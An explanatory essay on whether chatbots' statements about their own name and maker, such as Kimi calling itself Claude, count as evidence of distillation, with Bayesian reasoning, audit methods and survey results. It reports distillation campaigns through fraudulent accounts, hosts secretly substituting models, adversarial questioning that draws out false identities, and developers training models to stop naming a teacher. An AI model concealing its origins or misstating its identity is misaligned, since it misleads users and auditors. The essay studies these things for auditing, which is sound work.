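# Can a language model's statements about its own training origins serve as evidence?

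## What a model can say about its origins, and what would make it evidence

Kimi is a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *The Identity Crisis* (2026), an opinion column in China-US Focus, recounted that in early 2026 Kimi sometimes introduced itself as Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic.

Chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. They readily answer questions about who made them, which version they are and what text they learned from. A self-report is anything a model says about its own name, maker, parent models, training data or training dates. Companies and governments have quoted self-reports as proof of copying. They want to prove an origin claim, a specific claim about how a developer made a model, such as "Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs".

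A model's statement can be false and still be evidence for something else. Kimi's output "I am Claude" is false as a statement of its name, and nobody disputes that Moonshot makes Kimi. Critics quote the sentence to support a different claim, about how Kimi was trained. Whether it can support that claim depends on how the sentence got into the model.

### How a model gets a name

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, it may well continue with another question. A base model has no name of its own, though it can write a chatbot's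 lines if chatbots appeared in its training text.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tested a small version of OLMo 2, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has published its intermediate stages. The base model produced 765 continuations in which an AI spoke in the first person, and 74 percent of them came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. When the prompt asked a question directly, an AI spoke in the first person in only 0.8 percent of continuations.

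Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction on a small, curated set of example dialogues. Preference training often follows, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like it more likely. OLMo 2 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of pre-training text and only about 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning dialogues, yet the dialogues determined how it talks about itself. Šekrst found the phrase "as an AI language model" 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pre-training text, and 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues.

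Identity training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which name and maker to give, and it can be a tiny share of the data. Ai2's Tülu 3 learned its maker from 220 prompts in a set of about 940,000, according to *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Tülu 3 also sometimes credits other companies' models to Ai2. The 220 prompts seem to have taught it to answer "Ai2" when asked who made an AI, which is a broader lesson than Ai2 intended.

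The system prompt comes last. It is text that the developer or host places before the conversation, and the user normally doesn't see it. It often contains the model's name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) concluded that the chat websites of the models in its main studies all appear to use such text. Through the API, the interface other software uses to query a model, OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest gave markedly confused answers about its identity, especially when asked which version of Claude it was.

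A system prompt can also make a model misstate its name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gave seven models one another's names. In 29 of 38 pairings, the model used the assigned name in at least 90 percent of its answers, and the knowledge cutoff it gave changed to match.

### Copying outputs and copying weights

Fine-tuning dialogues can also contain another company's name if another company's model wrote them. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student to predict its answers, ordinarily without using the teacher's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method, since laboratories routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones.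 Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service.

Weight derivation means making a model by modifying the weights of an existing one. A developer may fine-tune them, merge them with another model's, or compress them by storing each number less precisely or deleting some. The developer needs the weights themselves, and can download them if the owner has published them but otherwise has to license or steal them.

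Fine-tuning and distillation leave different evidence in a model's weights because they start from different weights. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight slightly from its old value, so the new model stays close to the original across millions or billions of numbers. We would not expect that closeness between two models that began from separate random values. In distillation, the student only has to match the teacher's predictions, and very different sets of weights can yield similar predictions.

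Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested this in *Training Leaves Traces*, using models with about 30 million weights. Their score compares the structure peculiar to each model's weights, and is 1 for identical models and around 0 for unrelated ones. Every weight descendant scored at least 0.855, even after losing 70 percent of its weights. Distilled students averaged 0.002 and independent models 0.003. There were only three students, and all the models were tiny by present standards, but the result is what one would expect from the mechanics.

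Distillation shows in the student model's predictions. In the experiments of *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first among the candidates. One student began as Qwen-2.5-3B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and was then trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Either company would be a correct answer to the question of where that model comes from.

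### Five origin claims

It helps to split the question of where a model comes from into five.

| Origin claim | Example | Who can normally know |
|---|---|---|
| Name and maker | "This is Kimi, and Moonshot makes it" | The developer, and the host that runs the model |
| Weights it derives from | "The developer fine-tuned model B" | The developer; a holder of both sets of weights can test it |
| Teacher | "The developer trained it on outputs of model T" | The developer, often incompletely; T's owner sees part of the story |
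| Datasets | "The training text included this newspaper's archive" | The developer, and outsiders if the developer publishes the data |
| Dates | "The text ends in June; training finished in November" | The developer |

*TokenPrint* (2026) similarly separates detection methods that test for a particular teacher from those that test for the use of particular texts or datasets. A positive result on one of these claims doesn't settle the others.

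The teacher is the hardest of the five to identify, even for insiders. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent and attributes to three Chinese laboratories. Records like these can show that somebody collected outputs, but not whether they trained a model on them, because any training would have happened on someone else's computers.

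The student's developer may not know either. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the ancestry of four models through papers, code and dataset descriptions. One was DR Tulu. The main text of its paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models, but the appendix mentions more data from ScholarQA, a tool whose code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In several cases the tracing revealed upstream models that the developers hadn't known about. Across the four releases, 350 confirmed links ran through data that another model had generated, filtered or otherwise processed, compared with 28 through weights.

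At the other extreme, a few developers publish everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every stage, checkpoint and data point of their model, so outsiders can look up much of what they would otherwise have to infer. Most commercial models have no comparable public record, which is why people ask the model instead.

### Testimony and trace

A statement can be evidence in two ways. One is as testimony, which counts because the speaker knows the fact. Šekrst, writing about models' claims about consciousness, sets two conditions that apply to claims about origins with little change. The statement must be about the system that produces it, and the fact must play a part in producing it. In her example, when a person says that it is raining, the rain is part of why they say it. A recording of the same sentence is not evidence of today's weather, however sincere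 the original speaker was. The test is whether the answer would change if the fact were different and the question stayed the same.

A model with good identity training passes indirectly for its name and maker. The developer knows the name and wrote it into the training examples or the system prompt, so a different name would have produced a different answer. The model's answer is the developer's testimony at second hand, about as reliable as the label on a bottle. The teacher usually has no such label. Training adjusts the weights on one passage after another, and it doesn't link a passage to its author unless the passage includes the author's name.

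A model's statement about its origins can be evidence even though the model doesn't know what they are. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature because heat moves the mercury, and a statement is likewise evidence of a fact when the fact makes the statement more likely. If a developer trains a student model on a million of Claude's answers and some of them contain the words "I'm Claude", the student becomes more likely to produce those words. Krishna and Jain (2026) argue in *STEMMA* that students pick up a teacher's way of representing its identity along with its skills.

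Even a tape recording is evidence of whose voice the recorder picked up. Šekrst says much the same of the models in her study, that their statements fail as reports of an inner life but "remain excellent evidence" of where they came from. But she had the training text and could count the sentences in it. Someone who has only the chatbot must infer from its statement what the training text contained, and then who supplied that text, even though a web page that quotes Claude can supply the same words as a distillation campaign.

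Many things besides a model's actual origins can affect what it says about them, whereas little besides temperature affects a thermometer. The strength of a model's statement as evidence therefore depends on how much more often the model would make it if it were true than if it were false.

### Weighing a statement

The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Then

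posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the origin claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before questioning model M, an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its developer trained it on the outputs of model T. Suppose also that 40 percent of models with such training name T at least once when answering a fixed set of questions, and that 10 percent of models without it do too. If M names T, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1 and the probability to 50 percent. Equivalently, of 100 such models, 20 had the training and 8 of those name T, while 8 of the other 80 also name T, so half of the 16 models that name T had the training.

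Changing the two rates, still with invented numbers and a prior of 20 percent, gives this:

| Models with the training that name T | Models without it that name T | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 25% |

How strongly a model's claim to be Claude suggests that it was trained on Claude depends on how often models trained on Claude make that claim, divided by how often other models do. Doubling the first rate strengthens the evidence exactly as much as halving the second. An argument that a model trained on Claude would naturally call itself Claude addresses only the first rate. Without the second, the claim could be strong evidence or almost none.

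Estimating the denominator requires reference models, which are known or assumed not to have had the suspected training, and a careless choice of them can bias the result. For example, the Pile is a training corpus from before chatbot transcripts were common, and Šekrst found the phrase "as an AI language model" nowhere in its 383 billion tokens. A model trained only on the Pile could hardly name Claude, so a comparison group of such models would make the denominator zero and the ratio infinite. A fair reference model is trained on web text from roughly the same years as the suspected model's.

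Reference models also have to be independent of one another. Thakur and Khoury note, about their own test of weights, that descendants of one root model are not independent samples. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one Llama model would be closer to one observation than to twenty. Even with independent models, if a suspect scores higher than all *n* of them, the comparison can't support a p-value (the chance of so extreme a result from an unrelated model) smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in eight for seven reference models.

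The ratio also depends on how the claim is worded. A model may be likely to make the same statement whether the developer deliberately distilled T or some of T's outputs reached the training data from the open web. The statement is then weak evidence for one explanation over the other, even if it is strong evidence that the model was trained on some of T's text.

A model's failure to name a suspected teacher is weak evidence that it did not learn from that teacher. In the first invented case, a failure to name T has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and lowers the probability from 20 percent to 14. A developer can weaken this evidence further by training the model not to name T. Under Krishna and Jain's adversarial questions, direct false claims of identity fell from 61 percent of conversations with Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent with K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect stronger identity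 training but did not establish the cause. Such training could stop a model from making these claims without removing whatever else it had learned from a teacher.

Asking M the same question again adds little evidence about how it came to name T. If M names T ten times out of ten, it would be a mistake to multiply the likelihood ratio of 4 by itself ten times, which would give odds of about a million to one in favor before accounting for the prior. Multiplying is valid only if, whether the claim is true or false, earlier answers don't make later ones more likely. But once M has named T, it is likely to name T again in either case, because the same weights and system prompt produce both answers. The second answer's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Repetition mainly gives a more exact measure of how often M names T.

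A model's odd choices recur when a question is repeated. *Forty Questions* (2026) relies on this to identify models by their one-word replies to prompts like "Name a color". A shared cause can also change all of a model's answers at once. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 answers on 17 July and in none of 40 on 20 July. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* attributes the difference to a probable change on the server. The fifty answers therefore amount to two observations of the service.

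### Black-box and white-box access

How much of this an investigator can sort out depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the replies. *Forty Questions* describes a caller who sees a model's name through an API, but not its weights or how the host serves them, so even the name is an origin claim that needs checking. Of the 96 endpoints tested there, 92 matched the model they advertised, one ran a substitute, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained.

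White-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights, lets an investigator compare the model directly with a suspected ancestor, although Thakur and Khoury's method needs both models' weights and works only if the two have the same number of layers and the same internal width. The investigator can also control everything that precedes the question. Šekrst used that control to remove the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. First-person references to being an AI fell from 33.8 percent of the finished OLMo 2 assistant's continuations to 5.2 percent. A black-box user of a chat website cannot run that experiment, and usually cannot remove the system prompt either.

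A model's weights are still not a record of its training. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that many upstream models are used only to filter text, clean it or judge answers, which leaves little or no trace in the final weights. Identifying those upstream models requires the developer's documents.

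## Collecting self-reports and measuring how often they are wrong

Investigators estimate the two rates in a likelihood ratio by asking models who they are, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. A screenshot of a single chat usually isn't enough evidence because it doesn't show which model answered, what text the model was given beforehand, or how many less interesting answers the user discarded.

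### Establishing what is answering

Self-reports are best collected through the API with no system prompt, because a model will usually repeat a name given there. Web search and other tools should also be off, or the model may look itself up.

Even if a researcher sends no system prompt, the host can add its own text to the model's input. This shows up on the bill, because hosts charge by the token, normally including the tokens they add. A one-word message such as "hi" should be billed as only a few tokens, for the word and the chat template, so if it is billed as 200, someone has added text.

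*AgentProv* (2026) describes a stricter version for models with published templates. The auditor calculates how many tokens the message should take under the official template and compares that with the host's figure. Some templates insert text, such as today's date, that a host may legitimately omit, so the auditor leaves it out of the count. The scan covered 75 endpoints, each being one host's offering of one model. On one endpoint, the surplus over the expected count varied from call to call, which would fit hidden text on only some calls. An investigator should therefore record the token count for every answer, not only for an initial test message.

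The additions can be large. *Forty Questions* lists the input tokens billed for "What is today's date?" as 12 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 90 to 93 for Kimi K3 and 1,247 for xAI's Grok 4.7. These calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many hosts, so either OpenRouter or the developer could have added the text. The billed count is also only a lower limit on what the model was given. Five models gave the correct date when billed for just 11 or 12 tokens, and a model that hasn't been given the date can only guess it.

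Hosts may also add a default system prompt when the caller sends none. One endpoint for Kimi K2.5 billed 19 more tokens than other endpoints for a question sent without a system prompt, but only 1 more when the caller supplied one. In such cases, the investigator can switch hosts, or run the model on their own machine if its weights are public.

OpenRouter by default chooses a host for each call, so the investigator should pin one host and forbid substitutes. On the day of the audit in *Forty Questions*, four of ten unpinned calls to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick apparently went to an endpoint that identified itself as Gemma 4, a Google model, in two of three answers. On two other hosts, Maverick named Llama and Meta every time. Those two Gemma answers were correct, because the host was serving Gemma 4 under Maverick's label. Three test messages came to 20, 43 and 24 tokens there, which are exactly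 Gemma 4's counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The endpoint's one-word answers also matched Gemma's.

### Asking the questions

Investigators should ask the questions in many phrasings and several languages, because some models give a wrong name in response to only a few of them. In *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese. It called itself ChatGPT when asked its name, and a DeepSeek model when asked which company developed it. An investigator who asked only in English would have missed these errors. But trying more languages until one produces a wrong name, and reporting only that result, would make errors seem more common than they are. Investigators therefore have to fix the list of questions beforehand and report the results for all of them.

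Each question needs repeating because models choose their words partly at random. The record should include the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. If none of five answers gives a wrong name, the true rate of wrong names could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 320 such answers, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. This assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question in the same language are not fully independent.

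Every repetition should be a new conversation, since a model's answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Answers given after the questioner corrects a model show how it responds to correction. In the March survey's follow-up questions, Qwen3.5 Plus dropped its claim to be a Google model as soon as the questioner supplied its real name. Kimi K2.5, offered the same correction, was skeptical in one run and said in another that it would have to take the idea seriously.

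Leading questions need their own control. A model may say yes to "Are you Claude?" because it tends to agree with whatever the user suggests. Researchers can measure this yes-bias by asking about made-up names, as an August 2026 sweep did with Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says yes to Claude 30 percent of the time. If it also says yes to Solace 28 percent of the time, its answers about Claude are almost no evidence of a connection to Claude. If it never says yes to Solace, its yes answers about Claude need an explanation other than yes-bias.

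It also helps to ask a model about its real maker. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that Google's chatbot Bard, asked in Chinese, agreed that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. A habit of saying yes would not explain the denial.

Investigators should ask control models the same questions on the same days. One kind of control is the suspect model served by other hosts, as the Maverick case shows. Reference models are another kind but are harder to find, because few developers publish enough to establish what a model did not learn from. Ai2's Olmo models are useful because their training data is public. When their assistant versions gave a wrong name in the August sweep, it was consistently ChatGPT, and anyone can search the data for the text responsible. An investigator with the money can also make controls by training two copies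 of a small open model on data that differ only in whether they include the suspected teacher's answers.

Finally, each recorded answer needs a date, because a developer can correct an embarrassing one before a dispute gets going. Kimi K3's claim to be Claude appeared and disappeared within three days in July. In 2023, the Chinese company iFlytek faced accusations that its Spark model was ChatGPT under another name, after the model's output appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same paragraph naming iFlytek.

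### How often models give a wrong name

Four surveys give some idea of how often self-reports are wrong. Their designs differ too much to compare their headline figures without the columns in between.

| Survey | Models | Questioning of each model | What counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 27 | Up to 77 questions, stopping at the first error | Wrong name or maker, but also wrong links, abilities or self-description | 7 models (25.93%) |
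| *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, March 2026 | 102 | 32 prompts, 56 calls | Another model's or maker's name, in the answer or the visible reasoning | 38 models (37%) at least once |
| August 2026 sweep | 190 | 8 questions in 8 languages, 5 times each | A name outside the model's own family | About 60% of models at least once; about 8% of answers |
| Krishna and Jain, August 2026 | 16 | 90 or 120 adversarial conversations | A direct first-person claim to a wrong identity | 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model |

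The August sweep is the most informative about ordinary questions such as "Who are you?". It used no system prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and pinned hosts, and another model extracted the names from the answers. The sweep included 180 of the 238 models on OpenRouter and ten that ran on the researcher's own setup. It left out the other 58 OpenRouter models because every available host added text, and the March survey left out 25 models for the same reason. Both therefore provide little evidence about models that the public can use only with hidden instructions.

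The 60 percent figure mostly reflects how many answers each model gave, and doesn't mean that most models don't know their names. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1 percent of its answers, or at most three out of 320. A model that errs independently in 0.3 percent of its answers has a 62 percent chance of at least one error in 320 answers and about a 15 percent chance in 56. The rise from 37 percent of models in March to 60 percent in August is therefore not evidence that models got worse.

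Error rates vary widely between models. If half the models are wrong less than 1 percent of the time and the overall rate is 8 percent, the other half must average at least 15 percent. In March, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77 percent, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39 percent. Producing "I am Claude" once in 300 answers is different evidence from producing it in every third answer, so an investigator should calculate the likelihood ratio for the observed rate.

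Which wrong name a model gives also matters. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 misnamed themselves in the August sweep, they named Claude about 95 to 100 percent of the time. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong far more often, in 88 percent of its answers, but its wrong names covered more than a dozen identities and the most common made up less than half, so they don't suggest any particular origin. A consistent wrong name at least calls for a specific explanation, whether distillation or something in the public web text. For a claim about teacher T, the number to record is therefore how often the model names T.

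Most wrong answers in the August sweep named ChatGPT or Claude, so those are the names we should find least surprising from a model with no special connection to them. When asked leading questions, models agreed most readily that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none agreed that they were Mistral or Llama. A general habit of agreement would not favor some names over others.

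Across all models, the rate of wrong names was lowest in English and highest in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave them often in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

The host usually mattered less. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 misnamed themselves at similar rates through Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter and Amazon's service. On Google's cloud, Opus 4.8 misnamed itself significantly more often, even though the sweep had screened that host for added text. Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear difference there. Nobody has explained the increase for Opus 4.8, but it means that a rate measured on one host may not hold on another.

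These surveys count wrong names among models whose training is mostly secret. None of them measures the false positive rate needed in a dispute over distillation, which is how often models that never learned from T's outputs name T. Some of the models that named Claude may well have learned from its outputs, so counting them all as false positives would make the test look less reliable than it is. Excluding them because they named Claude would be a worse mistake, since the false positive rate would then be zero no matter how reliable the test is.

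### Family, tier and version

Whether an answer is wrong depends on how exact it has to be. On 5 December 2026, Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, with no system prompt, and allowed several weighted guesses (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026). The models identified their family but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or version. In ordinary chat products, the system prompt contains this information. Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and they cover only two companies' models, but *Know Thyself?* (2025) had already found that models can generally identify their family and may fail to identify their exact model.

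If Opus 5.5 calls itself Opus 5, that is an ordinary error and doesn't suggest that it came from another developer. The August sweep counted only names from outside the model's own family, but Li and colleagues include GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 as an example of confusion. A survey that combines errors within and outside the family will overstate how often models name a competitor.

Variengien also gave models web access and a coding environment in which to test their own abilities. The models barely changed their estimates of themselves. Most of the change came from working out when their training text ended and assuming that they must be a model released after that date. An answer reached this way is deduced from public release dates, which is a good reason to collect self-reports without these tools.

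### What dissimilar outputs can rule out

Li and colleagues also tested whether the seven confused models had copied the models they named. They gave models questions from HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers, and compared how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two sizes of GPT-2 used them at very similar rates, while the confused models generally differed from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names came from hallucination, where models make things up, and not from replication or reuse.

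The comparison is evidence against the crudest accusation, that a company is simply reselling ChatGPT under its own label, because the answers should then have ChatGPT's mix of words. But the measure is rough even for this purpose, because unrelated models sometimes looked alike. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, were similar on one set of questions and quite different on another.

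Dissimilar outputs are much weaker evidence about distillation. A developer can train a model on trillions of tokens of its own choosing and add a small share of ChatGPT's answers. Most of the model's style will then come from elsewhere, so its use of parts of speech need not resemble ChatGPT's. A model can learn a name from far less data, as Tülu 3 did from a couple of hundred identity prompts. Dissimilar outputs are therefore likely whether or not the training data included some of ChatGPT's answers, and the likelihood ratio for that claim is near 1.

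A model can pick up a false name from ChatGPT's answers in its training data, so calling the error a "hallucination" doesn't rule out that source. Li and colleagues assumed from the outset that developers were acting in good faith, so their study wasn't designed to detect developers who weren't.

### Wrong names under adversarial questioning

Krishna and Jain designed their questions to draw out inconsistent answers, and they got far more of them than the March survey did with plain questions. MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model, directly claimed a wrong identity in 82 percent of conversations, or 96 percent including hedged claims. Step-3.5-Flash did so in 66 percent, compared with 27 percent in the March survey, and Kimi K2.5 in 61 percent, compared with 39 percent. The rates for GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B stayed near zero. Most of the wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or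 Google.

Error rates can change considerably between versions of a model, so each version needs to be tested separately. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus made direct wrong claims in 74 percent of conversations, compared with 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus.

These figures show that a model can be brought to give a wrong name, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would do so unprompted. An AI judge gave all the final verdicts, and a manual check of some of them found that it was inconsistent in separating direct from hedged claims. Krishna and Jain call their own results correlative. The March survey had excluded Grok 4.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 because every available host added hidden text, so Grok's near-zero rate may be partly due to an instruction that told it its name.

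Adversarial questions can be useful in an investigation, but only if reference models get exactly the same treatment. If a suspect model names a particular origin in 60 percent of its answers, that is weak evidence when unrelated models name the same origin in 50 percent of theirs under the same pressure.

### What a usable record contains

The Maverick endpoint shows how quickly an endpoint under investigation can disappear. According to *Forty Questions*, the finding was reported to the host and to OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts on 15 October, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint. Anyone examining the claim now has to rely on the saved transcripts.

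A record that would survive this has to let a stranger repeat the test, or at least recount the results. It should contain:

- the exact model label, the host, the route to it, and the date and time of every call;
- everything sent, including the system prompt or its absence, the temperature, the reasoning setting and whether tools were on;
- the input tokens billed for each call, with the expected count or the count from other hosts;
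- the full list of questions, fixed in advance, with every answer in its original language, including refusals and failed calls;
- the visible reasoning, kept apart from the answer, because the two can disagree: one endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash wondered in its reasoning whether it might call itself Gemma, and then answered that it was DeepSeek;
- the scoring rule, saying whether a wrong version counts and who or what read the answers, since a simple word search can't tell "I am ChatGPT" from "I am not ChatGPT";
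- the rate for each name, broken down by question and language, with the number of answers behind it;
- the same results for the invented names and for the control models, with what is known about how each control was trained.

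## Why a model names the maker it names

A good record of a model's answers shows how often it calls itself Claude, but not why. The name can come from the system prompt, from identity training, from names common on the web, from an association between a writing style and a name, or from examples in which another model introduces itself. These causes produce different patterns of answers, so an investigator can often rule some out.

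### Names that the host or developer supplies

A name in the system prompt should appear in nearly every answer and every language, often with the exact version, and should disappear without the prompt. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied resellers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. When the system prompt gave the expensive model's name, every substitute identified itself by that name. Self-reports can also be wrong when the model hasn't been replaced. DeepSeek's model, queried through DeepSeek's own API, identified itself as ChatGPT in 64 percent of fresh conversations. Tian calls self-reports "useless in either direction" for identifying a reseller's model.

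A model with identity training should give the right name and maker, usually in the developer's stock wording. Mistakes should be most common where training examples were few, such as in a neglected language or after an oddly phrased question. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much post-training can reduce these mistakes. Adversarial questions got the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to claim another model's identity in 20.8 percent of attempts, and the post-trained version in 0.1 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell only from 28.8 to 8.2 percent.

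Models that reason before they answer also seem to identify themselves more accurately. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested four of them in 320 trials, and in 314 they corrected the questioner and named the right model family. The older models in its main studies, which don't reason first, did not identify themselves as clearly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than whether they were each other.

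### Names from the web

If nobody has taught a model its name, it tends to give a famous one. Anyone can search the pre-training text of Ai2's Olmo 3, and that text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. When researchers asked the base model OLMo-3-32B about its identity, it claimed to be GPT in 25.6 percent of answers, Claude in 4.0 percent, DeepSeek in 4.0 percent and Gemini in 2.3 percent. The number of mentions predicts which name the model gives most often, but not how large the lead is. The text mentions ChatGPT about 950 times as often as DeepSeek, but the model claimed to be GPT only about six times as often as it claimed to be DeepSeek.

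If models learn to name the wrong maker from web text in their pretraining data, unrelated models from the same years should make the same mistakes, mostly naming ChatGPT, and the base model should make them before any post-training. iFlytek gave a similar explanation in defense of its Spark model. According to Li and colleagues, the company said Spark gave out a link to OpenAI's developer pages because it had learned from standard datasets that contain such links, and it mentioned Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

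### A name as part of a character

Web text also contains a great many transcripts that show how ChatGPT or Claude writes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general account of what a model does with such material. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate the characters it reads about, including real people, fictional characters and real AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

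The account explains some odd results. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to talk about harming people, apparently because the sort of character who slips security holes into someone's program is often malicious. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds may say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

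In the Pangolin experiment, a name brought a behavior with it. A behavior might equally bring a name. If so, the chance that a model gives a particular name would depend on two things:

probability of the name, given the style ∝ how common the name is × how well the style fits it

Bayes' rule applies again here, this time as a rough description of what the weights compute. It would make ChatGPT the default answer for almost any assistant, and a model would give a less common name like Claude only if the assistant's style were recognizably Claude-like. Marks and colleagues don't apply their account to makers' names, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains. They also warn that evidence from inside models may make the account look stronger than it is, because the parts of a model that researchers can currently interpret may be disproportionately left over from pre-training.

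### The transfer experiment

An experiment from July 2026 tested whether writing style alone can convey a name. The researchers took 1,000 everyday prompts from No Robots, a public dataset with human-written answers, excluding its chatbot role-play. They collected new answers to these prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They filtered out anything that mentioned a model, a laboratory or AI. The human answers served as the control.

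They then fine-tuned open models on one set of answers at a time using LoRA, which takes little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The intervention is light, since one pass through 1,000 answers in batches of 64 takes about 16 updates. They then asked each model 22 identity questions, eight times each and without a system prompt, and had GPT-4.1-mini classify the 176 answers.

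OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude 52.8 percent of the time after being fine-tuned on Sonnet 4's answers, 54.0 percent after Sonnet 5's answers, and 2.8 percent after the human answers. The fine-tuning text did not contain "Claude" or "Anthropic", so the name must have come from pre-training.

Training on human answers raised the base model's claims to be GPT from 25.6 to 45.5 percent, and training on GPT-4o's answers raised them to 70.5 percent. The rise after training on human answers happened without an AI teacher, so a model's claim to be GPT does not prove copying. The likely explanation is that the human answers taught the base model to behave like an assistant, and the assistant it had read most about was ChatGPT. After training on them, it named a model in 62.5 percent of answers, up from 50.0, and a larger share of those names were GPT.

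Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on the identity OLMo-3-32B claims. Both parts of the formula may help explain this. Web text from the relevant years contains far less about DeepSeek than about ChatGPT. The GPT name is famous, but the researchers suspect that GPT-5.5 no longer writes like the ChatGPT of those transcripts. They suspect the same of Sonnet 5, which generally transferred its name less well than Sonnet 4, though not to OLMo-3-32B.

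The effect also varied with when a model's pre-training text ended. Eight of nine base models claimed to be GPT significantly more often after GPT-4o's answers. The exception was Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, a corpus from before chatbot transcripts were common. Newer models also claimed to be Claude more often after Claude's answers, and the newest, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, claimed to be Gemini more often after Gemini's. This is roughly the order in which the chatbots became common on the web. But nine models can't isolate the date as the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in other ways too, and larger models showed more transfer than their smaller siblings.

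The fine-tuned models rarely named their actual teacher and usually named an older, more widely discussed model from the same family. For example, one large Qwen3.5 model fine-tuned on Sonnet 4's answers said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We would expect this if the teacher's style points to a family and the model takes the specific name from web text.

To separate the effect of style from that of content, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, without formatting, and repeated the training on the three finished assistants that the original answers had affected most. Nearly all of the effect vanished in two of the three. DeepSeek-V3.1 still claimed to be Claude 28 percentage points more often than after training on human answers, down from 66 points with the original answers, so content seems to matter as well for that model. Because the rewriting changed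 wording and formatting together, the test can't show which of them produced the effect.

Style can also spread between models without training. Tian found that a model that takes over a conversation from another model starts to write like it. When Tian had the earlier turns rewritten in a third model's style, the replies moved toward that style. Tian didn't measure which names the models gave, but if style affects the name, then a model's statement about its identity is weak evidence in a long conversation that another model began.

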